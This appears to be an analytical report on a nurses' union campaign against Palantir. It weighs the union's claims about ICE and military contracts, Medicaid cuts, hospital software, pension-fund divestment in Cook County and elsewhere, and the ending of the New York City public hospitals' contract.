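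Enrollment figures are weaker evidence. Enrollment in Medicaid and the related program for children fell by almost 3% in ten months of 2025, and an expert quoted by KFF Health News suspected that immigrant parents' fears might explain part of the drop. But people also lose Medicaid when their income rises or they miss a deadline, and the total doesn't separate immigrants from everyone else.

KFF Health News' *With ICE Using Medicaid Data, Hospitals and States Are in a Bind* describes hospitals' dilemma over whether to warn immigrant patients that ICE might see the addresses they give Medicaid. A warning could frighten some patients away from urgent treatment, but without one they could hand over an address without knowing the risk.

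The nurses' warnings about Medicaid data are well founded, but a patient who hears that "Palantir is in our hospitals" might wrongly conclude that those hospitals already report to ICE. Ending a Palantir contract could reassure some of these patients, but the hospital would still bill Medicaid for their emergency care, and the state would still report the payments to CMS.

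## Why did nurses join the hospital dispute to Palantir's government contracts?

National Nurses United (NNU) argued that hospitals shouldn't pay a company that helps ICE arrest immigrants and helps Israel fight in Gaza. It added that the federal government was spending heavily on enforcement while cutting health care, and some nurses said that Palantir's presence damaged their role as healers. The government contracts behind these arguments are real, but the two largest sums the union cites are spending limits, and Palantir may never receive the full amounts.

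### Detained children first, staffing later

National Nurses United changed its emphasis from one event to the next. In April, its press release on the Frist gala led with patient care at HCA. On August 27, the union opened with detained children and ICE, then moved on to the federal budget, statements from five allied groups and Palantir's federal contracts. It mentioned hospital beds and the scheduling tool Timpani near the end, although three days earlier it had put them before the federal contracts.

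In its petition to hospitals and elected officials, National Nurses United blames Palantir's technology for "ICE killings," deportations and wars, and asks readers to "fund health care, not warfare." The petition doesn't mention staffing or any complaint about how the software works on the wards.

The union probably chose each opening to suit the occasion. A gala named for HCA's founding family was a natural place to talk about HCA. The protesters were spread across eight cities and many had never used Timpani, so they needed a subject they all cared about. In December the union returned to staffing with its report *Programmed to Understaff*.

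Nurses whom reporters quoted in August often discussed both the hospital dispute and Palantir's government contracts. In Asheville, Rebecca Speas talked about ICE and the armed forces and then about short-staffed shifts, Cardinal & Pine reported. In Chicago, the nurse Elizabeth told Harrison that Palantir was responsible for children "disappearing into ICE detention centers" and for children killed in "the genocide in Gaza," then talked about hospital software and staffing.

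### What the contracts are worth

The table separates the most that each agreement allows from the money that agencies have committed.

| Agreement | Maximum value | Money committed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Ministry of Defense, January 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| ICE's ImmigrationOS, April 2025 | No separate limit given | $30 million at first, with more work later |
| US Army, July 2025 | $10 billion over up to ten years | Nothing under the agreement itself |
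| Department of Homeland Security, February 2026 | $1 billion over five years | About $105 million by around mid-2026 |

The Army agreement is the largest, and the union describes it least accurately. The U.S. Army (2025) announced that it was merging 75 contracts into one and that defense agencies could buy Palantir's commercial products at a discount. The $10 billion is a cap, "not any specific obligations or commitments." The Army's chief information officer called the deal "one of many" such agreements the Army was considering, according to Nextgov's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025).

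In its August 27 release, the union said the deal was for sharing data "across federal agencies, enabling unprecedented surveillance power." The Army's announcement contains nothing like this. The union may have confused the deal with a plan *The New York Times* had reported two months earlier in "Trump Taps Palantir to Compile Data on Americans." Alvarez lists that article beside his interview with three of the nurses.

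The union is much more accurate about ImmigrationOS, the $30 million immigration system that it says would "identify immigrants for deportation." OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* reproduces ICE's reasons for buying it. ICE wanted help choosing and arresting people, tracking those who leave the country on their own, and organizing deportations. The union mentions only the first of these, which is the most relevant to patients who fear arrest.

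The $30 million paid for only the first five and a half months. ICE added the work to an existing order, according to ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025). That September, ICE awarded another contract to support the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (2025). By April 2026, ICE had committed $150.7 million to the original order, according to a copy of federal spending data on the website Voidly. That total also covers an older case management system, so the cost of ImmigrationOS alone is unclear.

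The Department of Homeland Security committed no money when it signed its agreement with Palantir. The federal procurement record, FPDS (2026), lists the agreement's purpose as software licenses, maintenance and setup for the whole department. By around mid-2026, agencies had committed $104.9 million, about a tenth of the agreement's limit, according to the contract database HigherGov.

The union's "$1 billion contract" therefore overstates the spending so far, but the orders support its view of what the money is for. According to HigherGov, ICE placed a one-year order for $86.3 million in May. That order makes up about 82% of the money committed, and Voidly says it is for modernizing the system that ICE's deportation branch uses to manage its cases.

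Much less is public about the agreement with Israel. Palantir announced in January 2024 that it would supply technology "to help the country's war effort," according to CTech's *Palantir supplying Israel with technology to help in war effort* (2024). Bloomberg's *Thiel's Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech* quoted a Palantir executive, Josh Harris, on "war-related missions" and reported that neither side disclosed which technology the agreement involved. The announcement confirms that Palantir agreed to support the war but doesn't show what part its software played in any strike. NNU cites Israeli human rights groups, an association of genocide scholars and a United Nations committee that have called the war a genocide, which Israel denies.

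The union says Palantir received $2.5 billion from the federal government between 2009 and 2025, but that figure may be too low. SamSearch's *US Army awards Palantir $10 billion enterprise agreement for data modernization* (2026) reports $687 million in US government revenue for the first quarter of 2026 alone, up 84% from a year earlier. That implies about $373 million for the first quarter of 2025, or roughly $1.5 billion for the year if revenue didn't fall in later quarters. That would leave only about $1 billion for 2009 through 2024, so the union's total probably omits some of the company's government work, perhaps subcontracts or classified projects.

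### How Palantir defends this work

Palantir doesn't seem to have answered the nurses publicly, and it has defended its government work mostly in general terms. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, says the company has safeguards against government overreach, according to SamSearch's *DHS engages Palantir with $1 billion ISR contract for surveillance system*. He has been blunter about Israel. CTech reported that in March 2024, after employees had left over Palantir's support for the country, he told CNBC the issue was bigger than Israel and asked, "Do you believe in the West?"

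The company has said less in public about its work for ICE. Its spokesperson did not answer Axios' questions about its growing role in immigration enforcement for *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). Palantir did explain the work to its staff on an internal wiki page, which described the company as "a more mature partner for ICE." 404 Media published the page in *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*.

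This was a change from 2020, when Palantir declined some immigration work because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement," according to New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine. In February 2026, Levine asked Palantir's board for an independent assessment of the human rights risks, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE*.

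Safeguards are a reasonable answer to the fear that officials will misuse data if they work, but the Immigration Policy Tracking Project also summarizes two reports that raise doubts about whether they do. According to a user guide for ELITE, officers may need to turn off normal safeguards during "special operations." In a Maine lawsuit, observers of ICE operations allege that agents kept dossiers on them in a database that Palantir hosts, though the court would have to establish what happened. Even safeguards that worked perfectly wouldn't satisfy a nurse who objects to the deportations themselves.

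Palantir has replied in more detail to health workers in Britain. The British health campaign group Medact published the company's objections to one of the group's briefings in *Right of Reply Responses* (2026). Palantir said that a project in New Orleans was philanthropic work for the mayor's office, not the police, and did not involve predictive policing. Medact corrected the name of the client but kept its description of software that predicted who might commit violence or become a victim of it.

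### Does a hospital's money help ICE?

The nurses mainly argue that the fees hospitals pay Palantir support a company whose other work harms their patients. Dropping Palantir would protect those patients only if Palantir makes ICE more effective and losing hospital customers would weaken the company or persuade it to change.

ICE provided some of the best evidence that Palantir matters to its work. It told contracting officials that lacking ImmigrationOS "severely limits" its ability to carry out the president's orders, and that only Palantir could deliver the system without unacceptable delays. ICE had a reason to exaggerate, because this justification let it avoid competitive bidding. Still, Palantir had worked with the agency for more than a decade, and another company would probably have taken longer to deliver the system.

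The financial effect of one hospital leaving is much weaker. Health care as a whole made up only about 7% of Palantir's revenue in 2024, and a hypothetical hospital contract worth $2 million a year would have made up about 0.07%. Even if every hospital left, ICE could keep paying for the Palantir software it uses.

The campaign could still work by making Palantir's customers in other industries, such as banks or retailers, worry about their reputations too. Palantir would then have much more to lose than hospital fees. The union claims that protests have already made the brand "politically toxic," but its August releases give no figure for lost business.

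A nurse may think it wrong for her hospital to do business with Palantir even if ending the contract changes nothing, much as someone might refuse to buy from a shop that mistreats its workers. This is probably the most defensible version of the argument, especially for Gaza. The union mentions the killing of more than 1,500 health care workers there but has no evidence that American hospital fees affected the war.

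### Would patients avoid a hospital because of its supplier?

Cathy Kennedy, one of the union's presidents, began explaining the protests to Kolhatkar by saying "everyone trusts a nurse." Andrew Gesler, the nurse in Maine, told reporters he was there "as a healer" and that Palantir "gets in the way of that," according to the Bangor Daily News. If immigrants associate a hospital with ICE, they may come in later and sicker, or not at all.

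For this to count against a Palantir contract, patients would have to know about the contract and avoid the hospital because of it. Most patients don't know who makes a hospital's scheduling or billing software. Many immigrants fear data sharing, but those fears could be just as strong at a hospital that has never bought anything from Palantir.

The union's campaign also makes more patients aware of the hospital's Palantir contract. A protest outside a hospital could frighten away patients, at least until the hospital cancels the contract or convinces them that their records are safe. Nurses can still warn of a real risk, but this is a good reason for them to say exactly which data ICE has received and from whom.

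### H.R. 1 and the trillion dollars

The union is right that H.R. 1, the 2025 budget law, cut more than $1 trillion from health spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) puts the reduction at $1.1 trillion over ten years and estimates that 10 million more people will be uninsured in 2034. Medicaid loses the most. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Medicaid, CHIP, and Affordable Care Act Marketplace Cuts* (2025) puts the cuts to Medicaid and a related children's program at $990 billion, before allowing for overlaps between provisions. KFF's *How Has Projected Medicaid Spending and Enrollment Changed* (2026) gives $911 billion for Medicaid.

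With these cuts, Medicaid spending should still grow, but more slowly than it would have without the law. Over three-quarters of the Medicaid reduction comes in the last five years of the decade, according to KFF's *Allocating CBO's Estimates of Federal Medicaid Spending Reductions Across the States*. A hospital that was short of nurses in August 2026 had therefore felt only a small part of the reduction.

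The August 27 release wrongly says that the trillion came from "Medicaid and Medicare." The law slightly increases spending on Medicare, the program mainly for older people, by $1.7 billion. The union may have been thinking of automatic cuts under a separate budget rule, which the Congressional Budget Office (2025) examined after the law passed. But Congress overrode those cuts, according to the union's own research. The union's August 24 notice more accurately named Medicaid and subsidies for private insurance.

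Even if the Army and Homeland Security spent the full $11 billion their agreements with Palantir allow, that would be only 1% of the $1.1 trillion, so ending both agreements would hardly help Medicaid. The union's argument works better as a criticism of what Congress chose to fund, with Palantir as an example, but a hospital can't change those choices by switching suppliers.

H.R. 1 also delays a federal rule on nursing home staffing until September 30, 2034. The union didn't mention this delay in its August releases, though it is much more clearly connected to nurses' complaints about short-staffed shifts than Palantir's defense contracts are.

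### Are 600 hospitals at risk?

The union's warning about "more than 600 hospitals" comes from its own study, *A Preventable Crisis* (National Nurses United, 2026). The union examined five years of accounts from 3,911 hospitals and found that 602 were already in severe financial distress before the cuts it was studying. It then estimated how much worse the cuts would make those 602 hospitals' finances, but it didn't forecast how many would close.

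In the model, the hospitals' combined annual deficit rises from $10.16 billion to between $15.37 billion and $17.88 billion. The number of hospitals making a profit falls from 96 to 37 in the milder scenario and 23 in the harsher one. The union calls this a worst case because the model assumes that hospitals do nothing to save money or raise more.

H.R. 1 also accounts for only part of the added losses, because the model includes the end of extra insurance subsidies in 2025 and a 2% reduction in Medicare payments. That reduction has been in place since 2013, except for a pause during the pandemic, so the hospitals' recent accounts should already include it. If they do, the union has counted it twice.

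Another problem is that the study treats each hospital as if it stood alone. Its list includes two HCA hospitals in Florida, Highlands and Pasadena. HCA could cover their losses, but it could also close them.

Other researchers have found fewer hospitals at risk using different criteria. Public Citizen's *The Big Ugly Threat to Safety Net Hospitals* found 446 hospitals that had lost money between 2022 and 2024 and depended heavily on Medicaid and similar programs, according to CNY Health's *Hundreds of U.S. Hospitals at Risk of Shutting Down From Medicaid Cuts*. Before the law passed, university researchers counted more than 300 rural hospitals at risk, according to KFF Health News' *'One Big Beautiful Bill' Would Batter Rural Hospital Finances, Researchers Say*. The claim that "hundreds of hospitals" are at risk is well supported. Public Citizen's approach is a better test of the Medicaid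 cuts, because a struggling hospital with few Medicaid patients has less to lose from them.

### Automation on wards and in arrests

The union and its allies also see the same approach in Palantir's hospital and immigration tools. Both give the user an estimate, such as the number of patients on a ward or the chance that an address is current. A manager or an ICE officer could trust the number too much, and neither the patient nor the person at the address could normally correct it.

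The comparison counts against Palantir only if the tools share a fault, such as bad data or pressure on staff to accept recommendations. A general resemblance isn't enough, because many other companies' programs work the same way. Evidence that officers raided wrong addresses wouldn't show that Timpani schedules too few nurses.

The nurses also object to the two tools for different reasons. They could accept a scheduling tool that gave every shift enough nurses with the right skills. But a more accurate ELITE would help ICE find more people, which the protesters want to prevent.

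### The case for judging hospital software separately

A hospital can reasonably reply that its job is to treat patients, and that it should choose software by whether it is safe, useful and worth the price. HCA's spokesperson in Asheville defended Timpani by describing what it does for nurses. In Britain, a senior health service official reportedly told colleagues to "maintain focus" despite human rights objections to Palantir. Amnesty International UK replied in *Amnesty warns NHS data chief Palantir human rights concerns are not noise* that the health service had to take the evidence seriously.

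Most people would agree that a supplier's conduct matters as well as its product. A hospital shouldn't buy surgical gloves made with forced labor, for example, even if they are cheap and fit well. The disagreement is over whether Palantir's conduct is bad enough to outweigh the software's benefits, and people who disagree about immigration or the war will often disagree about this too.

Leaving Palantir could also hurt patients. If a tool really detects sepsis earlier, switching it off before a replacement is ready could lead to deaths. The risk is much smaller for a scheduling program, which managers could replace with spreadsheets for a while, though this would take many extra hours. Some nurses say that other companies can do the same work for hospitals. If so, critics might ask why ICE couldn't replace Palantir just as easily. The nurses could fairly answer that ICE has had its software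 adapted to its work for over a decade, but they would need to show that the hospital tools are easier to replace.

Other hospital suppliers work for the military. Microsoft and Oracle have both formed partnerships with Palantir to serve the US government, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and Palantir team up on AI for US defense* (2024). Oracle also owns one of the country's main patient record systems. A hospital would find it very hard to follow a rule against every supplier with defense contracts. The nurses could defend a narrower rule against companies that build tools for finding people to deport. That rule would still exclude Palantir, but it wouldn't explain the union's objection to the Army agreement.

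Some of the union's members surely disagree with its positions on ICE and Gaza. A nurse who wants more staff on her shift but supports deportations may be less willing to join a staffing campaign that also calls for abolishing ICE. Unions often take political positions that some members oppose, and members can vote for different leaders. But the union cites no member vote or poll on Palantir's government work in either August release. It surveyed members about AI in 2024, so it could ask them about this too.

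## Why did Chicago nurses target the Cook County pension fund?

Nurses at Cook County's public hospitals are county employees, so they pay into the county's pension fund and help elect the trustees who run it. The fund probably owns about $28 million of Palantir shares, roughly 0.2% of its assets. Selling them would probably be easy and would make little difference to the pensions or to Palantir's finances, so a sale would matter mainly as a public rejection of the company.

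### What the nurses asked for

Fox 32 Chicago reported that the union called on the fund's retirement board to fully divest the $28 million. The nurses made the demand at the protest, according to the station's video report, *Chicago nurses protest Palantir, demand pension fund divestment*. The board doesn't seem to have answered publicly.

The pension fund demand seems to have been added locally. National Nurses United (NNU) didn't mention the fund in its two national press releases or on its Chicago sign-up page. The closest reference was from Kenny Morris of the American Friends Service Committee, who said in an NNU release that Palantir had no place in "our investments." But county nurses were already part of the campaign. Brenda Langford, a nurse at Cook County Health, spoke at the July protest against Senator Dick Durbin, according to NNU.

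Harrison reported that "millions of dollars in nurses' pension funds" are invested in Palantir. This is only loosely true, because nurses have no separate fund. The Cook County fund pools the contributions of all its members, including jail guards and office workers.

Some speakers at the rally wanted the money to go to local communities, education and health care. Selling the shares wouldn't give hospitals or schools money to spend, because the law reserves the fund's money for pensions and running costs. The trustees would have to reinvest the proceeds. They could choose Illinois investments, which state policy encourages, but only if those investments were prudent.

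### Is the $28 million figure right?

The union's figure of $28 million seems to be the only public one for the fund's Palantir holding, and the union didn't give a source. It may have used the fund's own accounts. The Illinois Pension Code's *To submit an annual report* (2026) requires the fund to give the county board a detailed statement of its affairs every July, as of the previous December 31. Palantir's share price was about $178 at the end of 2025, so a $28 million holding on that date would have been about 158,000 shares.

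A rough estimate of what the fund would own if it simply held Palantir in proportion to the US stock market comes out close to the union's figure:

1. The fund had $14.8 billion on March 31, 2026, according to Mackanych (2026), in *Cook County commits $150m to Pantheon’s fifth global infrastructure fund*.
2. Its target for US stocks was 33% of assets, according to the Cook County Pension Fund's *Investment Policy Statement* (2020). That makes about $4.9 billion.
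3. Palantir was worth about $420 billion at the end of 2025, in a US stock market worth roughly $70 trillion, so it made up about 0.6% of the market.
4. The fund's expected holding is therefore about $29 million (4.9 billion × 0.6%).

The estimate mixes figures from different dates, and the fund may have changed its target since 2020, but it makes the union's figure believable. It also suggests that the trustees may never have chosen Palantir, because a fund that buys the whole market holds about this much of its stock.

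The $28 million is 0.19% of the pension fund's assets. The pension fund put more than five times as much, $150 million, into the single infrastructure fund that Mackanych describes.

Outside managers probably hold the shares for the fund. In 2020, the fund listed the S&P 500 as the benchmark for one manager, Rhumbline, and an index of large, fast-growing companies as the benchmark for another, Russell. Palantir now belongs to both indexes. The fund's other US stock managers mostly had benchmarks of smaller or cheaper companies, so they would be less likely to own it. If the arrangement hasn't changed, Rhumbline and Russell probably hold most of the fund's Palantir shares.

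### What the trustees may lawfully do

The fund had nine trustees under the 2020 policy. Current employees and pensioners elect seven of them, and the county's comptroller and treasurer, or people they choose, fill the other two seats. The nurses therefore have more influence over the fund than over a hospital chain's board. They could run for a seat or campaign for candidates who want to sell.

But Illinois law limits how far a trustee can follow the voters' wishes. It requires trustees to act only to provide benefits and pay the fund's costs, to invest with the care of a prudent expert, and to diversify. A trustee who voted to sell only because she opposed deportations could face a legal challenge, even if most members agreed with her.

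The trustees would have a stronger case if they argued that Palantir's government work made its shares riskier. Their policy already commits them to considering "sustainability factors," including how a company is run and how it affects society, if these are relevant to an investment. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, made a similar argument in his February letter to Palantir's board. Audacy's *NYS pension funds scrutinize Palantir over ICE contract* quotes him on "material reputational and human rights risks to Palantir." A Cook County trustee could use the same reasoning but would need evidence that these risks threaten the value of the shares.

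The fund has excluded companies before. Its 2020 policy bars its managers from buying shares in companies on a list of those doing business in Sudan. The trustees based that ban on findings by the US government, which had accused Sudan of sponsoring terrorism and genocide, and by the Illinois legislature, which had called such investments unduly risky. By contrast, the US government is one of Palantir's largest customers.

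The Sudan policy also lets managers keep shares they already own. If the trustees copied it for Palantir, the fund would stop buying the company's shares but could keep its whole $28 million stake, which the nurses asked it to sell.

A court might not object to the fund selling such a small holding. In 1989, Maryland's highest court let Baltimore require its pension funds to sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa, partly because the cost was low. Illinois courts don't have to follow that decision, but a judge could find it persuasive.

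The state legislature could also order the fund to sell its Palantir holding. Illinois already bars its state retirement systems from investing in some kinds of company, including those that boycott Israel. A bill would extend the restrictions to for-profit companies that contract to "shelter incarcerated or detained persons," according to the Illinois General Assembly's summary. Palantir sells software and doesn't run detention centers, so the bill probably wouldn't cover it. The summary also lists an exception to the existing rules for investments worth no more than 0.5% of a system's assets. The county fund's holding is well below that level, so a law against Palantir with the same exception might not force a sale.

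### Selling a share and leaving an index fund

How hard it would be to sell depends on who legally owns the shares. An investor can track an index in two ways.

In a separately managed account, the pension fund owns the shares directly, and a manager buys whatever is in the index. The trustees can tell the manager to leave one company out. The manager would then sell the Palantir shares and reinvest the money in the rest of the index, which would be quick and cheap.

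In a commingled fund, many investors pool their money, so no single investor can remove a company. Suppose Cook County had $2 billion in such a fund, with 0.6% of it in Palantir. To drop that $12 million in Palantir shares, the county would have to withdraw the full $2 billion and move it to a fund without Palantir, perhaps with higher fees.

In 2020, the Cook County Pension Fund had rules for a separately managed account that tracks a US stock index, so it could probably use the easier method. The trustees would first have to change those rules, which require the manager to replicate the index. The account's returns would then differ slightly from the index's. For example, if Palantir's return beat the index's by 50 percentage points in a year, an account without Palantir would trail the index by about 0.3 points (0.6% × 50).

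### Would a sale cost the pensioners money?

Nobody can know the effect in advance, but the amounts are small for a fund of this size. The table shows what would happen if the fund sold its $28 million of Palantir shares and bought other stocks that rose by 10%.

| What Palantir's shares do | Effect of having sold | Share of the fund's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Double | $25.2 million worse off | 0.17% |
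| Rise by 10% | No difference | 0% |
| Halve | $16.8 million better off | 0.11% |

Palantir's recent returns are a reason to keep the shares. The price rose by about 135% in 2025, so a fund that sold at the end of 2024 would have missed that gain. However, the high price makes the shares risky. Palantir made a profit of about $1.6 billion in 2025, and at the end of that year investors valued the company at around 260 times that amount. If its growth disappoints them, the shares could fall a long way.

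An opinion piece in Common Dreams warns that pension funds invest too heavily in technology companies, including Palantir, and that the end of an AI bubble "could empty the pockets of millions of workers." This is a reasonable argument for owning fewer technology shares, but it doesn't explain why a fund should sell Palantir and keep much larger holdings in other AI companies. It also overstates the danger to Cook County's nurses. Their pensions depend on their salaries and years of service, not on how the fund's shares perform, and the Illinois constitution protects their promised benefits, so most of a loss would fall on the county and its taxpayers.

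Excluding a whole industry can cost a fund more than excluding one company. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that US alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had earned higher returns than comparable companies. One reason may be that some investors avoid these shares, so others can buy them for less. The nurses asked the fund to drop only one company, but other campaigns could ask it to drop more, and the costs could add up.

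### Would it affect Palantir?

Palantir wouldn't lose money directly if the pension fund sold its shares on the stock market, because another investor would buy them. A sale can hurt a company if it lowers the share price, because the company may want to issue new shares or pay its staff in them. But Cook County's holding is about one fifteen-thousandth of Palantir. The investment company Vanguard owned $38.3 billion of Palantir shares at the end of 2025, almost 1,400 times as much, according to MarketBeat's *Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund Has $18.26 Million Stock Holdings in Palantir Technologies* (2026).

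Even a very large campaign may have little effect on share prices. In 1999, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan reported that the boycott of apartheid South Africa, which many American pension funds and universities joined, had little visible effect on the value of companies with South African operations. Their study was about financial markets, so the boycott may still have helped in other ways, such as by making apartheid harder for politicians to defend.

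The best argument for the nurses' demand is its political effect. If a public fund in the country's second-most-populous county declared Palantir unfit to own, campaigners could use the decision to lobby hospitals and other funds. The moral objection to doing business with Palantir also applies to owning its shares. CWA District 1, a union making the same demand in New Jersey, calls pension money workers' "deferred wages."

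But the wages in the fund belong to all its members. Some of Cook County's jail guards may support what ICE does, and others may not want the fund to take political positions at all. Audacy points out that politicians of both parties have used public pensions to promote their policies. If trustees can sell shares in a company because it helps ICE, the same reasoning would allow trustees elsewhere to sell shares in companies that refuse.

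Opponents of divestment often recommend engagement instead, which means keeping the shares and using them to press for changes. Levine did this when he asked for an independent review in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, pointing out that Airbnb and Uber had commissioned outside assessments of similar risks. But engagement isn't very promising for Cook County either, because Palantir's share structure gives three of its founders just under half of the votes, and the county's 158,000 or so shares are a tiny part of the rest.

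### The state board is a different investor

The county fund is easy to confuse with the Illinois State Board of Investment, which also has its offices in Chicago and invests public employees' pensions. The board manages money for state employees, judges and legislators, according to its *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2026). It doesn't manage county nurses' pensions, and neither body can order the other to sell.

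At the nurses' rally in August, Husam Marajda of the Palestinian Community Network said that the state board had tripled its investment in Palantir since 2025. Harrison's article gives no figures for this, and the claim remains unconfirmed. It is plausible if Marajda meant the value of the shares, because Palantir's share price rose from about $76 at the end of 2024 to about $178 a year later. An unchanged holding would have become worth 2.35 times as much, so the board would have needed only 28% more shares for the value to triple over that year (3 ÷ 2.35 = 1.28).

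If he meant that the board tripled its number of shares, the rise in price explains none of the increase, and the board or its managers must have bought many more. Comparing the number of shares in the board's lists of holdings from both dates would settle the question.

The Illinois State Board of Investment probably holds more Palantir stock than the Cook County pension fund does. The board had $30.2 billion at the end of 2025, with 45.9% in global stocks, according to its *Defined Benefit Plan Investment Information as of December 31, 2025* (2026). Palantir was roughly 0.4% of the world stock market at the time, so the board would have held about $55 million of it if its stocks matched the market. The actual holding could be quite different if the board's managers chose to own more or less.

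The Palestinian Community Network has protested at the board's quarterly meetings for two years, starting well before the nurses' campaign against Palantir. Lamkin (2026) reports in *Illinois pension board hit with protest demanding divestment* that close to 100 people took part on September 28, 2026. They wanted the board to stop investing in companies they consider war manufacturers, including Palantir and Motorola, and objected to its Israeli bonds. Lamkin lists antiwar, socialist and Green Party organizations among the groups there, but not NNU.

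The board let only 20 protesters inside. Lamkin, an activist who writes for *People's World*, calls this a clear violation of the state's open meetings law. However, a limit could be legal if the room was small. The protesters had hoped to confront State Treasurer Michael Frerichs, the board's vice chair, but he didn't attend. They planned to return on December 8.

### Which investors have sold Palantir?

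The clearest examples are European. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, said in October 2024 that it had sold its Palantir shares, worth about $24 million, because the company's work for Israel could put Storebrand at risk of violating human rights and international humanitarian law. NL Times' *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility* (2026) reported in April that ABP, the biggest pension fund in the Netherlands, had also withdrawn. ABP had held €825 million of Palantir about six months earlier.

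American public funds have been much more reluctant to divest. Sludge's *These State Pension Funds Invest in Palantir* (2026) asked eight state funds how they reconciled the investment with their own policies on issues like human rights. None said it was considering divestment. Only the New York State Common Retirement Fund said it was engaging with the company, and it called divestment "a last resort."

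The table compares the decisions. The New York State figure is from the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Palantir stock faces scrutiny due to public pension investment exposure*, which cites Sludge.

| Investor | Palantir holding | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storebrand | About $24 million | Sold, announced October 2024 | Legal and human rights risk from work for Israel |
| ABP | €825 million about six months earlier | Sold, reported April 2026 | Social responsibility |
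| Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund | $18.3 million after the sale | Sold 30.9% of its shares in late 2025 | None given |
| New York State Common Retirement Fund | More than $413 million | Kept its shares and engaged with Palantir | Divestment is "a last resort" |
| New Jersey's state fund | More than $138 million | Took no action after hearing calls to sell | Council needed to think about it |

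The Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund's sale of Palantir shares shouldn't count as a success for the campaign. The fund, which serves local government employees, still held 102,735 shares afterward, and funds often take profits or rebalance their investments by selling part of a holding that has risen sharply.

New York's state fund, by contrast, more than doubled its Palantir holding in six months of 2025, according to *Petition calls for pension divestment from Palantir* (2026). The increase made Palantir one of the fund's 25 largest actively managed positions, which managers choose instead of copying an index. New York's holding is therefore probably harder to excuse than Cook County's as a side effect of owning the whole market. Raj Goyle, a Democratic candidate for state comptroller, started the petition for the fund to sell.

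New Jersey's campaign has been the most like Chicago's. A public employees' union demanded a sale, more than 150 people marched in Newark, and a member of Congress wrote to the state's investment council about his constituents' concerns (Menendez, 2026). The council's chair, Deepak Raj, told speakers at one meeting, "we will definitely think about what you've said," according to News From The States.

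Other campaigns have targeted Minnesota's state investment board, which Divest MN says has more than $57 million in Palantir, and the British universities' pension scheme, which held £45 million according to *Your pension, Palantir's war machine* (Tucker, 2026). Cook County's $28 million holding is smaller than either, so its trustees would give up less by selling. They might also be the first trustees of a large American public fund to sell Palantir explicitly because of its work for ICE, and would probably face more political and legal scrutiny than a sale of that size normally attracts.

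## Have hospitals ended Palantir contracts under pressure?

No American hospital system seems to have ended a Palantir contract early because of protests. New York City's public hospitals came closest, by deciding not to renew theirs. MaineHealth refused to end its contract but eventually told the public more about it. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a far larger Palantir contract, which the government extended in November 2026 while promising to look for a new supplier.

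### New York City's missing charges

NYC Health + Hospitals is the country's largest city-run health system, with more than 70 sites and over a million patients a year. On February 15, 2026, The Intercept reported that the health system had paid Palantir nearly $4 million since 2023 to help it collect money from Medicaid and other public programs. The software scanned patients' notes for services the hospitals hadn't billed. For example, if a nurse recorded giving a patient an infusion that was missing from the bill, the software could flag it so the hospital could add the charge.

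The contract became public because AFSC researchers obtained the documents through a public records request and gave them to The Intercept. Its report also revealed the clause on de-identified data. Within two days of the report, hospital spokesperson Adam Shrier told The Intercept in a statement that the hospitals used the software only for billing, partly because insurers were using AI to deny claims. He also said the contract would expire in the fall.

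Several community groups then called for an end to the contract and lobbied city council members, according to Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee. Residents testified against it before the council's hospitals committee. On March 16, Mitchell Katz, the hospitals' chief executive, told the council that the hospitals would not renew the contract in October. The Intercept's *Palantir Will No Longer Profit Off of New Yorkers’ Health Data* (2026) quotes his reason: "we always intended it to be a short-term solution." Katz said there had been no problems, that an "absolute firewall" kept patients' data away from Palantir's government customers, and that hospital staff would take over the analysis.

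### Did pressure end the New York contract?

Campaigners say the contract is ending because of pressure. National Nurses United wrote in its announcement of the May protest in Portland that the Purge Palantir coalition had "successfully pushed for" the contract's end. Popular Democracy and AFSC wrote in June that the hospitals had "dropped" the contract after pressure from organizers, and called it a "former" contract, although it still had about four months to run.

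The dates partly support Katz. Shrier gave the expiry date a month before the hearing and two days after the first news report, so the date can't have been a result of the campaign. A contract for a temporary job also fits the plan to do the work in-house.

But a contract due to expire can still be renewed, and Shrier didn't say in February that the hospitals would let this one expire. By the time Katz said they would, council members had heard from the contract's opponents. City politics may have mattered too. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had often criticized the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who has considerable influence over the hospitals and had recently renominated Katz. Renewing the contract would have been awkward even without protests, though the mayor's office didn't tell The Intercept its position.

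The pressure probably made a renewal less likely, but nobody has shown that the hospitals were planning one. A budget or hiring plan from before February 15 that moved the work in-house would support Katz's account, while a draft renewal from the same months would support the campaigners.

Ending the contract was also fairly cheap. The payments averaged well under $2 million a year, and the software did one job that the hospitals thought their own staff could do. Neither of The Intercept's articles gives how much money the software recovered, so it is unclear what the hospitals stood to lose.

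### How MaineHealth contests denials

MaineHealth is a private nonprofit system that cares for 1.1 million people in Maine and New Hampshire. It uses Palantir's software after an insurer has refused to pay, whereas New York mostly used it before that stage.

In *Testimony of Sarah Calder, MaineHealth* (2025), Calder told state legislators that MaineHealth received nearly 3 million claim denials in its 2024 fiscal year, or about 250,000 a month, and that the volume had risen by 25% in three years. Insurers eventually approved more than 91% of the denied claims. Calder was supporting two bills to restrict insurers' use of AI in denying claims, around the time MaineHealth was adopting AI to respond to denials. The two positions are largely compatible, because she asked for human review of denials and called AI "an important tool."

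Three million denials for 1.1 million people is almost three per person. MaineHealth probably counts every refused item, including repeat refusals of the same one, so the number of patients affected must be much smaller.

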